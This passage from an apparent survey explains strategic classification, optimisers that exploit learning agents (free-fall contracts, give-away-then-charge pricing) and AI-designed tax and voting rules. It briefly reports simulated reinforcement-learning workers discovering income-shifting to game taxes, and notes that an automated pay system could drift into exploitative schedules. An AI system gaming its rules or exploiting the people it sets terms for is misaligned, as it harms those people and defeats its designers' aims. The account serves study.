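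Subsidies for the disadvantaged group can leave applicants worse off. Suppose the lender has chosen a cut-off of 625 and now offers to pay half of group B's costs. Both groups can then afford 50 points, so the lender can eliminate its mistakes by raising the cut-off to 650. A member of group B who started at 610 used to buy 15 points for 0.6, but now needs 40 points and pays 0.8 as their half of the cost. No applicant in either group gains, and only the lender can benefit. Hu and colleagues found cases like this even when the lender counted a wrongful refusal as twice as bad as a wrongful approval. The harm comes from the higher cut-off, so a lender could avoid it by leaving the cut-off unchanged.

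Even if raising a score were equally hard for everyone, a group that starts with lower scores would bear a greater burden. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Creditworthy Black applicants therefore have to raise their scores more, on average, to meet a higher cut-off, and the gap between the groups grows as the cut-off rises. The researchers used real scores, but they assumed how hard it is to raise them and did not observe anyone doing so.

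### When a rule rewards improvement

A borrower who raises a score by paying off debt may have become a safer borrower. A lender that treated this as gaming would discourage repayment it should want. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, asked which kinds of effort a rule can reward when the rule-setter sees only the results.

In the paper's main example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. Students can study, which helps with both, or they can cheat on the test or copy the homework. Suppose that an hour of study adds 2 marks to each, an hour of cheating adds 3 marks to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 marks to the homework. Dishonesty is then the quickest way to raise either score on its own. The student's choice depends on how the teacher weights the two scores.

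| Weight on the test | Gain from an hour of study | Gain from an hour of cheating | Gain from an hour of copying | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 3 | 0 | Cheat |
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Study |
| 20% | 2 | 0.6 | 2.4 | Copy |

Any weight between a third and two-thirds makes studying the best choice. A student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying to raise both marks as much as one hour of study does. If cheating and copying each added 5 marks an hour, 24 minutes of each would be enough. That would save the student 12 minutes, and no weighting could make studying the best choice.

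Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this exchange rate determines in general whether a rule can induce a form of effort. A rule can do so only if people cannot get results at least as good from less effort of other kinds. They also proved that if some rule that always favours better results can induce the effort, a weighted sum of the results can too, so a more elaborate scoring formula gives the rule-setter no extra power in this model. Such a formula would not give teachers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's school a reason to keep the reasoning lessons either, because those lessons raise no measured score and teachers lose nothing by dropping them.

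The same reasoning applies to a review platform that ranks restaurants. An owner can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in, but better food raises both ratings and visits. If the platform balances the two measures, better food may be a cheaper way to rise in the ranking than buying reviews or check-ins. To find the right balance, the platform has to know how much each kind of effort raises each measure, and the model assumes it does.

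Choosing good incentives also requires knowing which efforts lead to real improvement. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019), Miller, Milli and Hardt consider a software company whose hiring algorithm favours applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. Contributing might make people better programmers, or better programmers might contribute more. Either explanation could fit the same records, but rewarding contributions will produce more skill only if the first is true.

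The paper proves that clever design cannot avoid this problem. Suppose a procedure could take any set of records and costs and either find a rule that induces improvement or report that none exists. Given the company's records and the constraint that applicants can change only their contributions, it would find a rule if and only if contributions raise skill. It would therefore have worked out the direction of cause and effect, which records alone generally cannot reveal. An employer can still learn this by experiment, so good incentives remain possible, but a company with only past data is guessing.

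Restricting the algorithm to features that cause the outcome can rule out measures that encourage real improvement. An exam mark does not cause knowledge, yet exams can lead people to learn if studying is easier than faking the mark. The designer needs to know both what causes the outcome and what people find easy to change. Miller and colleagues define improvement as an average over the population, so a rule can pass their test even if some of the people who respond to it end up worse than before.

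### Keeping the rule secret

If applicants knew nothing about the lender's rule, they would have no reason to buy points. The lender could leave the cut-off at 600 and make no mistakes, and honest applicants would pay nothing. Hu and colleagues found cases in which the lender and both groups would prefer a world where nobody could alter their features. Complete secrecy would come close to that, but people who wanted to improve would have no guidance.

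Hardt and colleagues reply that secrecy is "not a robust solution", because details leak and outsiders can work out a rule from its decisions. In Germany, people donated data to a project to reconstruct SCHUFA's secret credit-scoring algorithm. Applicants who learn about a rule in this way will know only part of it.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, asked what happens when a lender raises its cut-off to allow for gaming and then hides it. Suppose applicants in the loan example study other people's results and conclude that the cut-off is 649 when it is 650. Those who buy points stop at 649, and the lender refuses them all. This shuts out everyone who started between 600 and 650, half of the creditworthy applicants. If they had guessed 651, nearly all of them would have paid slightly more for points and got the loan. Such a small error can do this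 much damage because strategic applicants all stop at the same score.

The researchers then simulated secrecy with records of 20,222 loan applications to Prosper, an American peer-to-peer lender. Each simulated borrower estimated the rule from a sample of other borrowers' results and changed their features accordingly. With small samples, secrecy raised the lender's error rate by about 9 percentage points compared with publishing the rule, and it still added about 4 points when each borrower saw 4,096 results. When borrowers had seen few results, roughly half of the creditworthy ones who would have got a loan under a published rule were refused.

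Prosper's records also included a social network, so the researchers could simulate borrowers who learned only from their own contacts. One woman would have been approved without changing anything, but nearly all of her contacts had been refused, so she changed her features, and the lender turned her down because of the change. Another could have reached the cut-off easily, but she had few contacts and wrongly concluded that it was out of reach.

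These results count specifically against hiding a rule that the lender set as if everyone knew it. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases where secrecy made the lender more accurate, and a lender that knew what applicants believed could allow for their errors. In practice, hiding the rule makes those beliefs harder to predict. The simulation does not establish how much real lenders lose, because it used calculated rather than observed borrower responses and treated Prosper's own risk ratings as the correct answers.

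Learning from contacts also spreads knowledge unevenly. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (2021) models groups whose members learn about the rule from their peers. Some groups can end up less qualified than they started, even when the rule-setter chooses the rule that produces the most overall improvement and everyone responds as well as they can. The possible gap between groups is smaller when their information overlaps more.

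In *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (2025), Avasarala, Wang and Ziani compare people who take a noisy hint about the scoring rule at face value with people who weigh it against what they already believed. When people take hints at face value, the gap between groups can grow without limit as the hints get noisier. The group that can change more easily can suffer more, probably because its members change more and so go further in the wrong direction. The gap stays bounded when people weigh the hints against their earlier beliefs. Advice on how to interpret information about a score could therefore help even if the formula stays secret.

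People who are unsure of a rule may also aim for a safety margin. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) models people who put in enough effort to have a reasonably high chance of passing, and who may be mistaken about how their features affect one another. In the loan example, the applicant who started at 620 might aim for 660, at a cost of 0.8 instead of 0.6. That would protect them from a small error about the cut-off, but it adds to the social burden. Podimata notes that no model of partial knowledge has become standard, and different assumptions lead to different conclusions about who loses.

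### Effort with an uncertain result

Even someone who knows the rule exactly may not know what their effort will achieve. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (Xie, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) models unqualified college applicants who try to imitate successful ones, either by studying or by cheating, for instance by hiring someone to sit the exam. In the model, studying works only some of the time, and the college catches some of the cheats.

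Suppose that studying makes a student qualified half the time, and that the college catches a fifth of cheats, while the rest pass as often as qualified students. With a lenient pass mark, 95% of qualified students pass, as do 80% of those who studied without becoming qualified. Studying then gives an 87.5% chance of admission and cheating gives 76%. Now suppose the college raises the pass mark, so that only 80% of the qualified students and 30% of the unqualified ones pass. Studying then gives a 55% chance and cheating gives 64%. Cheating now offers the better chance of admission because the higher pass mark mostly hurts students who studied without becoming qualified.

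If the pass mark rises so far that hardly anyone gets in, the advantage of cheating shrinks again. Xie and colleagues proved that cheating rises and then falls in this way whenever the chance that studying succeeds and the chance of catching a cheat add up to less than one. If they add up to one or more, cheating becomes steadily more common as the pass mark rises. Studying always gives the better chance of admission in that case, but some students still cheat because they find it easier.

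Raising the cut-off, which was the remedy for gaming in the loan example, can here lead people who would have improved to cheat instead. A college could instead catch more cheats or make study more likely to succeed. Xie and colleagues also suggest changing what the optimiser maximises, by separately weighting the gains from successful study and the losses from failed study and from cheating. They show that suitable weights can reduce cheating and encourage study, sometimes with fairer results between groups. To choose the weights, the college would need to estimate how often study succeeds, how often cheating goes undetected and how burdensome studying and cheating are for applicants.

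## Theory: designing incentives for agents who learn by trial and error

A new delivery courier cannot calculate a best response to a pay formula that the company keeps secret and often changes. The courier tries different shifts and areas and goes back to the ones that paid well. Most strategic-classification models leave out this learning, which is reasonable if the rule stays fixed long enough for people to adapt. If the optimiser changes the rule while people are still relying on past experience, it can sometimes earn more than it would with any fixed rule, often at the learners' expense.

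### Regret and memory

Theorists judge learners by their *regret*, which is how much more they could have earned by acting differently under the same sequence of rules. Let *u*(*a*, *t*) be what action *a* pays, or would have paid, in round *t*, and let *a*ₜ be the action that the learner chose. Over *T* rounds,

external regret = [highest value of Σ *u*(*a*, *t*) for any single action *a*] − Σ *u*(*a*ₜ, *t*)

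A courier with high external regret could say, "I should have worked evenings all along." For the no-regret learners described earlier, external regret grows more slowly than *T*, so regret per round shrinks towards zero.

*Swap regret* also covers narrower complaints, such as "Whenever I worked lunchtimes, I should have stayed at home, but the evenings were fine." Let π be a list that names a replacement for each action. Then

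swap regret = highest value, over all lists π, of Σ [*u*(π(*a*ₜ), *t*) − *u*(*a*ₜ, *t*)]

One possible list replaces every action with the same one, so swap regret is never lower than external regret.

Regret measures how well a learner did, not how the learner made decisions. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, described a common way of deciding that they called *mean-based*. Let *U*(*a*, *t*) be the total that action *a* would have paid up to round *t*. A learner is mean-based if

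whenever *U*(*a*, *t*) < *U*(*b*, *t*) − γ*T*, the learner picks *a* with probability at most γ

where γ approaches zero as *T* grows. In other words, a mean-based learner rarely picks an action whose total is well behind the best one. Early rounds count as much as recent ones, so an action with a good start can stay ahead long after it has stopped paying. Many standard no-regret algorithms work this way. Bids by advertisers on Bing are largely consistent with no-regret learning, but this doesn't establish that the advertisers are mean-based.

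### A seller who starts by giving the item away

Braverman and colleagues asked how much a seller could earn from mean-based buyers. They had search advertising in mind, where advertisers bid repeatedly for the same space and search engines generally don't publish how they set minimum prices.

The paper's main example, converted here to dollars, has three kinds of buyer whom the seller cannot tell apart. Half value the item at $1, a quarter at $2 and a quarter at $4. Each buyer visits 600 times, decides on each visit whether to bid, and learns the price only after bidding. With a fixed price, the seller can earn at most $600 per buyer on average, for instance by charging $1. Alternatively, the seller could give the item away for 300 visits and then charge $4.

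| Value of the item to the buyer | Gain from 300 free visits | Loss on each paid visit | Paid visits before the buyer stops | Total paid to the seller | Buyer's final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $300 | $3 | 100 | $400 | $0 |
| $2 | $600 | $2 | 300 | $1,200 | $0 |
| $4 | $1,200 | $0 | 300 | $1,200 | $1,200 |

The seller now earns an average of $800 per buyer. Buyers who value the item at $2 pay $4 for it 300 times, because their total payoff from bidding stays above zero until the last visit. They have no external regret, since they end with a net gain of zero, the same as if they had never bid.

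The seller can earn even more by offering several possible bids, each with its own free period followed by an expensive one. Braverman and colleagues proved that a seller can time these periods so that every mean-based buyer keeps buying to the end and ends up paying nearly the item's full value, which averages $1,200 per buyer in this example. The same schedule works whatever the buyers' values are. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended this result to auctions in which several mean-based buyers compete.

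Braverman and colleagues argue that a sensible buyer could keep paying $4 for something worth $2, because the buyer doesn't know the schedule and can't tell whether the high prices are permanent or temporary. They accept that the auction is unnatural, and they also analysed buyers who never bid more than the item is worth to them. A seller cannot take the full value from these buyers but can still earn more than with a fixed price by lowering the minimum bid over time. In the example, if winners pay what they bid and the minimum is $2 for the first 200 visits and $1 after that, the seller earns an average of $700. Buyers who value the item at $4 keep bidding $2 throughout, because a $1 bid won nothing at first and the total gain from bidding $1 doesn't catch up with the gain from bidding $2 until the last visit.

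### The benchmark of one fixed rule

The $600 from a fixed price is a *Stackelberg value*, the most a rule-setter can earn by committing to one rule if agents respond optimally to it. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) uses this value as a benchmark for games in general.

An optimiser can provably earn very nearly the Stackelberg value per round from any no-regret learner by keeping to the best fixed rule, as long as none of the learner's actions is redundant. The learner must then settle on its best response to that rule, because its regret would build up if it kept doing anything else. If two actions tie for best, the optimiser can adjust the rule slightly to break the tie.

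Against a learner with no swap regret, the optimiser also can't earn noticeably more than the Stackelberg value. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. Within each group, that action must be close to the best response to the group's average rule, or the learner would regret not having swapped it for another. The optimiser therefore earns about as much from the group as it would by using the average rule throughout, and no fixed rule earns more than the Stackelberg value.

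The same ceiling holds for all no-regret learners in zero-sum games, or when the learner has only two actions. When a mean-based learner has three actions, an optimiser can sometimes earn more than the Stackelberg value. Deng and colleagues constructed a game with a Stackelberg value of zero in which the optimiser earns about 1 a round by playing one move for the first half of the rounds and another for the second half.

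### Contracts that pay well and then stop paying

*Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) found that a similar schedule works for pay. Suppose an employer pays a worker a share of what the worker produces, and the worker can idle, do modest work or work hard.

| Action | Cost to the worker | Output | Worker's payoff at a 50% share | Worker's payoff at a 25% share | Worker's payoff with no pay |
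|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modest work | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Hard work | 2 | 6 | 1 | −0.5 | −2 |

A share of 25% is just enough to make modest work worthwhile, and 50% is just enough for hard work. In each case the employer adds a tiny amount to break the tie. The employer keeps 3 units a round under either contract, and no other fixed share earns more.

Suppose the job lasts 100 rounds, and the employer pays 50% for the first 50 rounds and nothing for the rest. A mean-based worker chooses actions based on what each would have earned in total since the job began.

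| After round | Average share so far | Total for idling | Total for modest work | Total for hard work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 75 | 33% | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 100 | 25% | 0 | 0 | −50 |

The worker works hard for the first 50 rounds, and the employer earns 3 a round. When the pay stops, the total for hard work falls twice as fast as the total for modest work, so the worker switches to modest work. The total for modest work stays above zero until round 100, so the worker keeps doing it without pay and the employer keeps all 4 units of output a round. Over the whole job, the employer averages 3.5 a round.

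The worker gains 50 units in the first half and loses them in the second, for a total payoff of 0. No single action would have earned more over the 100 rounds, so the worker has no external regret. But swap regret is 50 units, or 0.5 a round, because the worker would have kept the earlier gains by idling instead of doing modest work in the second half. Swap regret stays at 0.5 a round if both halves of the job are longer. A worker with no swap regret would have stopped working soon after the pay ended.

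The employer's gain requires hard work, even though the worker works hard only in the first half. If the worker could only idle or do modest work, the employer would earn 2 a round in the first half and 4 a round in the second, an average of 3, the same as under the best fixed contract. This agrees with the result for learners with two actions.

Guruganesh and colleagues call this a *free-fall contract*. They proved that if the employer pays a share of output and the worker is mean-based, no other schedule can guarantee the employer more. Because the worker responds to the average share so far, the employer does better to move any pay offered during the decline to an earlier point, where it supports more effort. If the employer can set a separate payment for each outcome, other schedules are sometimes better. In one case found by computer search, the best free-fall contract earned the employer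 at most 0.753 a round, and another schedule earned at least 0.764.

The worker's average payoff equals what a fixed contract at the final average share would have given. Here that share is 25% and the payoff is 0, so the worker is no worse off than under a fixed 25%. Compared with a fixed 50%, however, the worker loses 1 unit a round and the employer gains only half a unit.

In some jobs the final average share is higher than the best fixed share, and both the employer and the worker gain. Guruganesh and colleagues constructed jobs with *n* levels of effort in which the total value created rises by a factor proportional to *n*, and the worker's payoff by a factor proportional to log *n*. In those jobs, a worker who used a more sophisticated algorithm with no swap regret would end up with less, because the employer would return to the best fixed contract.

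The employer also has to know when the job will end. If the job in the example continued unpaid after round 100, the worker would idle, and the employer's average would fall to 1.75 by round 200. The employer could instead pay 25% from round 101 onwards, but its lead of 50 units over the best fixed contract would stop growing, so its average would fall to 3.25 by round 200 and 3.05 by round 1,000. Guruganesh and colleagues proved that this problem is general. For any percentage advantage over the best fixed contract, if the range of possible end dates is wide enough, no schedule can guarantee that advantage at every end date in that range.

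An automated system that tests pay schedules and keeps the most profitable one could arrive at a free-fall contract without anyone intending it. But a fall in ride-hailing drivers' pay after a generous start would not be evidence of such a contract, since competition or weaker demand could also cause it.

### How much the optimiser can gain or lose while people learn

The benchmark results describe what happens in the long run. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, calculated how far from the Stackelberg value an optimiser's income can be when the learner still has some regret. Let *V* be the Stackelberg value, *r* the learner's external regret per round and *s* the learner's swap regret per round. For pay contracts, their bounds are:

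- If *r* is small, the employer can earn at least *V* − (4*R*/√*G*)√*r* per round.
- If *s* is small, the employer can earn at most *V* + (*R*/*G*)*s* per round.

*R* is the highest expected output. *G* is a margin such that, for every action, some contract makes that action better for the worker than any other by at least *G*. "Small" means that *r* is below *G*/2 and *s* is below *G*.

In the worked example, *V* is 3 and *R* is 6. If the employer can pay only a share of output, *G* is 1/3, because a one-third share makes modest work better than either alternative by 1/3. With swap regret of 0.01 a round, the employer cannot average more than 3.18.

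The lower bound is much weaker. With external regret of 0.01 a round, it is below zero, so it gives the employer no useful guarantee. Regret would have to fall to 0.0001 to guarantee the employer 2.58. Under good learning algorithms, regret per round after *T* rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*T*. If it were exactly 1/√*T*, reaching 0.0001 would take 100 million rounds. The bound describes the worst case, and employers may do much better in practice.

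The lower bound contains a square root because a small average regret can include occasional larger mistakes. A regret of 0.01 a round could come from a worker who loses 0.1 in one round out of ten, and a choice that lowers the worker's payoff by 0.1 can lower the employer's by far more. Lin and Chen proved that the optimiser's shortfall can be this large in some problems.

Low external regret alone does not guarantee this upper bound. The worker under the free-fall contract had zero external regret, and the employer still earned 3.5. The bound also fails for agents with private information, even if they have no swap regret. Lin and Chen point to auctions and to the games analysed in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022), where an optimiser can sometimes do much better than the Stackelberg value.

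### Setting rules without shared beliefs

The employer in the worked example knew what each level of effort would cost and produce. Often neither side knows something important, such as next month's demand. Economists usually assume that both sides hold the same beliefs about how likely each possibility is (a *common prior*), which lets the rule-setter predict how the agent will respond. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020) showed that a rule-setter can sometimes do nearly as well without this assumption.

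They use the example of a drug company that designs clinical trials to persuade a regulator to approve its drugs. Suppose both sides believe that a third of new drugs are good. Without a trial, the regulator rejects every drug, and with a perfectly informative trial it approves a third of them. The company's best trial passes every good drug and half of the bad ones. A drug that passes is then equally likely to be good or bad, so the regulator loses nothing by approving it, and the company gets two-thirds of its drugs approved.

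Now suppose nobody knows what proportion of drugs are good, and that proportion may change in any way over time. In Camara and colleagues' method, the company uses the record of past drugs to make calibrated forecasts of the next drug's quality. It then designs each trial as if the regulator shared its forecast, allowing for somewhat imperfect responses. Under suitable conditions, the company eventually does about as well as if it had used the best single trial throughout and the regulator had responded to that trial.

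The method bases each trial on the quality of past drugs, not on the regulator's past decisions. The regulator therefore has no reason to reject a good drug today to get more informative trials later. Similarly, drivers would have no reason to stage a shortage if logging off could not affect future fares.

Camara and colleagues also need the regulator to make full use of its information whichever trial the company runs. Low external or swap regret does not ensure this. A regulator with inside information could keep its regret low while using that information only for certain trials, which could drive the company away from a trial that would otherwise be best. The researchers therefore define a stricter measure, *counterfactual internal regret*, which also counts what the agent loses by ignoring any information that its behaviour under other rules shows it has.

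These guarantees are for the rule-setter and don't ensure a good outcome for anyone else. Under the trial that is best for the company, the regulator makes the right decision on two-thirds of drugs, the same proportion it would get right by rejecting them all.

The calculations become impractical when there are many possible states of the world, because the number of forecasts to calibrate grows exponentially. Collina, Roth and Shao (2023), in *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents*, found that the forecasts only need to be right on average across the rounds in which they lead the rule-setter to choose a particular rule and expect a particular response. This requirement is weaker than full calibration and makes the method feasible for much larger problems.

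Camara and colleagues had assumed that if two actions are almost equally good for the agent, they are almost equally good for the rule-setter too. This is false in the worked example, where a 50% share leaves the worker indifferent between hard and modest work, but the employer earns 3 from hard work and only 2 from modest work. For contracts that pay a share of output, Collina and colleagues replace the assumption with a safety margin. If the employer wants its preferred action to be better for the worker by 0.1, it can pay 55% for hard work and keep 2.7, or pay 27.5% for modest work and keep 2.9. The fixed contracts for hard and modest work were equally profitable without the margin, but now the employer should choose modest work. In some problems, however, no rule has a suitable margin.

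### Learning rules that protect the learner

People and firms can also choose how they learn. In the auction example, buyers who valued the item at $2 would have ended with $400 instead of nothing if they had copied the buyers who valued it at $1 and stopped 200 visits earlier. Braverman and colleagues built a learning algorithm on this idea. It also compares the buyer's results with what they would have earned by acting as if the item were worth less to them, and it avoids regret by that comparison too. They proved that a seller facing buyers who use this algorithm cannot do noticeably better than by charging the best fixed price.

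This protection relies on the seller not knowing which buyer is bidding, or on each buyer's value changing at random from round to round. A platform with user accounts can track one person whose value stays the same. *Robust Learning with Private Information* (Okumura, 2026) examines this case with an advertiser who bids through an algorithm the platform knows.

Suppose a click is worth either $12 or $20 to the advertiser, with equal probability. If the platform had to set one price, it would earn most by charging $12, and an advertiser with the higher value would keep $8 a click. A platform that can adapt might begin by charging $16. The advertiser's algorithm soon learns to bid if a click is worth $20 and to stay out if it is worth $12, so the platform can infer the value from the bids and charge $19.90 or $11.90 for the remaining rounds. Bidding is the advertiser's best response at either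 price, but it now keeps only 10 cents a click.

Okumura proved that a platform can do this to any algorithm with no external regret, including every algorithm with no swap regret. Regret compares the advertiser's actions at the prices the platform actually charged, so it doesn't account for the lower prices the platform would have charged if the advertiser had revealed less.

Okumura's alternative algorithm first behaves the same way for a short period, whatever a click is worth to the advertiser, and records the outcomes as a baseline. It then learns normally while checking new outcomes against that baseline. If they change in a way that suggests the platform is adapting to the advertiser, the algorithm stops bidding for good. A platform that knows this will earn more by keeping its terms steady. In the long run, the advertiser gets at least as much as it would have kept under the platform's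 best non-adaptive pricing, which is $8 a click if a click is worth $20. When the platform is not adapting, the algorithm learns about as fast as any algorithm can.

The protection depends on a credible threat to leave permanently. An advertiser with other places to advertise may be able to make that threat, but a driver who relies on one app to pay rent probably can't. Prices can also change for reasons unrelated to any one advertiser, such as a shift in demand. The algorithm might misclassify such a change as adaptation and leave a platform that was treating the advertiser fairly.

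### What exploitation requires

A free-fall contract depends on the worker giving old rounds as much weight as new ones. A worker who considered only the last ten rounds would stop after about five unpaid rounds, because the average share over those ten would by then have dropped to 25%. An employer that misjudged the worker's memory could therefore earn less than it would have with a fixed contract. The employer also needs to know the costs and output of each level of effort, although Guruganesh and colleagues note that it could learn these by sampling.

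Most of these results concern a single learner, whereas a pay algorithm usually deals with many people who affect one another's earnings. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret learners in which the optimiser earns less than the Stackelberg value. That value assumes that the learners reach a Nash equilibrium, where each independently makes a best response to the others. No-regret learners can instead end up with correlated actions, sometimes in ways that are worse for the optimiser. The optimiser can still guarantee itself a lower benchmark that allows for such correlation.

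The models also leave out communication between learners. If a colleague told the worker after round 50 that the pay had stopped for good, the worker would idle from then on. The employer would then average 1.5 per round over the 100 rounds, half of what a fixed contract would have earned. Drivers tell each other on forums when to log off, and they could also warn each other about pay.

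## Laboratory experiments: algorithms that design rewards and rules

The models so far show what an optimiser can gain if people respond in a particular way, for instance by making a best response. Since 2020, researchers have also trained algorithms to set taxes, divide money and place rewards, and then tested them on paid volunteers. Training takes far more rounds of play than researchers could run with people, so they trained most of these algorithms on simulated people first.

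### Taxes for simulated workers

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, built a simulated economy with four workers who gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins. More skilled workers earn more per house. A planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets and divides the revenue equally among the workers. The planner can change the rates at the start of each of the game's ten tax periods.

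Neural networks control both the workers and the planner. They start with no knowledge of economics and are trained by *reinforcement learning*, which means trying actions and favouring those that score well. A worker's score rises with income after tax and falls with labour. The planner's score is productivity (the workers' total income) multiplied by equality (one minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when everyone has the same).

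Training the planner and the workers at once is unstable, because new tax rates change which actions benefit the workers, whose behaviour in turn alters the effect of those rates. Heavy taxes chosen at random early in training could teach the workers to do nothing. Zheng and colleagues therefore first trained the workers without taxes, then gradually raised the highest rate the planner could set from 10% to 100%.

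The planner's score depends on what workers do after adapting to its taxes, so it searches for a performatively optimal rule. A planner that kept refitting its taxes to past incomes would at best reach a performatively stable one. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in a journal article also titled *The AI Economist*, say their design escapes the Lucas critique. That holds for the simulated workers, but real taxpayers may adapt differently.

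The strongest rival was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001:

tax rate at income *z* = (1 − *G*) / (1 − *G* + *αe*)

*G* is the weight the government gives to an extra coin for people who earn more than *z*, and *α* depends on how many people earn about *z* compared with how many earn more. The *elasticity*, *e*, measures how strongly incomes fall when taxes rise. If *G* is 0.2 and *α* is 2, the formula gives a rate of 44% when *e* is 0.5 and 29% when *e* is 1.

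In the 2020 simulations, the learned taxes scored 16% higher than the Saez formula. Compared with no taxes, they raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%. The 2022 article reports smaller gains over the Saez formula, of about 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten. When the planner maximised the workers' welfare, with extra weight on poorer workers, the gains were about 8% with four workers and 2% with ten.

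The formula did worse because it assumes that one worker's response to a tax doesn't affect other workers. In the simulation, a higher rate on the most skilled worker made that worker buy less wood and stone, which cut the incomes of gatherers who earned too little to pay that rate. A standard regression estimated *e* at 0.87, but the formula worked best when the researchers set it to about 3. With the values of *G* and *α* above, this change in *e* would cut the tax rate from 31% to 12%. The 2022 comparison used the best-performing elasticity and the 2020 one used a regression estimate, which may explain some of the difference between the reported gains.

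The workers also learned to game the taxes by shifting income between periods, which nobody had programmed them to do. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins in a period and 20% on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 100 in tax, while one who earns 200 in the first and nothing in the second pays 70. Workers shifted income under the Saez and learned taxes, which both had lower rates in some higher brackets, but not under a copy of the US federal schedule, in which rates only rise. The learned taxes still scored highest, since the planner had trained on workers who were free to shift income. But because the planner was scored on equality and productivity, its training did not push it to close a loophole that did little damage to either.

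### People under the learned taxes

For the 2020 paper, Zheng and colleagues also paid Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to play a simplified version in groups of four. Players couldn't trade because the researchers found no trading interface that was usable enough. The players also produced less than the simulated workers, so the researchers cut the income thresholds for the tax brackets to a third of their original values. Instead of letting the planner adapt, the researchers picked one fixed tax schedule from the learned ones that had done at least as well as the baselines in simulation.

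Each session had four five-minute games, one with each tax system, in random order. In a first batch of 58 people, the learned schedule did about as well as the Saez and US schedules on equality times productivity, and significantly better than no taxes. In a second batch of 57 people, it did significantly better than all three alternatives on the welfare measure that favours poorer players.

The 16% advantage over Saez therefore didn't carry over to people. The experiment had no trade and used a frozen planner, so it can't show whether human behaviour was the reason. The researchers also dropped 14 of the 125 games for having a total player income below 1,000 coins, mainly to exclude people who had connection problems or never moved. But income was one of the outcomes they were measuring, so this could also have removed games in which a tax made people give up.

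Some players did things the simulated workers had not learned to do, such as using houses to block others from resources or trapping them in corners. Because a tax period lasted only 30 seconds, players had little chance to discover income-shifting.

In *Deep mechanism design*, a review of this research, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) point out that the original planner set tax rates above 50% at every income level and up to 80% for lower earners. They doubt that such taxes would be politically acceptable. A planner can account for acceptability only if its objective includes it.

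### A rule trained to win votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained an algorithm to design a rule that people would vote for. Their game has four players and lasts ten rounds. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same smaller amount, except in the equal version, where all four receive 10. Players choose how much to put into a common fund, which grows by 60%, and a rule divides the fund among them.

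Suppose the richer player contributes 5 of 10 coins and the three poorer players each contribute both of their coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and three simple rules would divide it as follows.

| Rule for dividing the fund | Richer player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of income contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

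With equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin contributed, so each player earns the most by contributing nothing and still taking a share of what the others contribute. In a first experiment with 756 people, contributions under this rule fell over time. Sharing in proportion to coins contributed removes the incentive to contribute nothing but preserves the inequality. Sharing in proportion to the fraction of income contributed encouraged the poorer players to give more, but in unequal groups the richer player's contributions stayed flat.

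To find a more popular rule, the researchers used about 4,000 sets of pilot data to train neural networks to imitate players. In the pilots, people's votes depended mainly on how much they received relative to their income, so the simulated players voted on that basis. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then searched for a rule that would win the simulated players' votes. The researchers tested that rule on new people, added the results to the training data and repeated the process.

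In the final tests, each group played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, in varying order. The group then voted on which rule to use for further paid rounds. Each rule's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

| Rival | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 513 of 776 (66.2%) |
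| In proportion to coins contributed | 450 of 740 (60.8%) |
| In proportion to the fraction of income contributed | 951 of 1,744 (54.5%) |
| Rule trained on simulated players who maximised their own earnings | 421 of 736 (57.2%) |
| Trained human referees | 62.4% of 244 players |

The learned rule paid people largely by the fraction of their income they contributed, but it gave almost nothing to those who contributed less than about half. When incomes were most unequal, it won 47.4% of votes against a simpler rule based on the same fraction, which was not reliably different from an even split.

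The rule trained on self-interested players paid mostly the three poorer players and neglected the richer one. Real players in the richer role soon stopped contributing, and even the poorer players ended up with less, although favouring three players out of four looks like a way to win a majority. Assuming that players maximise their earnings did harm only when incomes were unequal. When everyone had the same income, this rule was about as popular as the one trained on imitations of people.

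The human referees were 61 former players who practised for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote they won. They rewarded poorer players too little for contributing most of what they had. The voters didn't know whether a person or an algorithm had divided their money, so the result shows that they preferred the algorithm's decisions. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that the voters might have chosen differently had they known.

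### A planner for a shared resource

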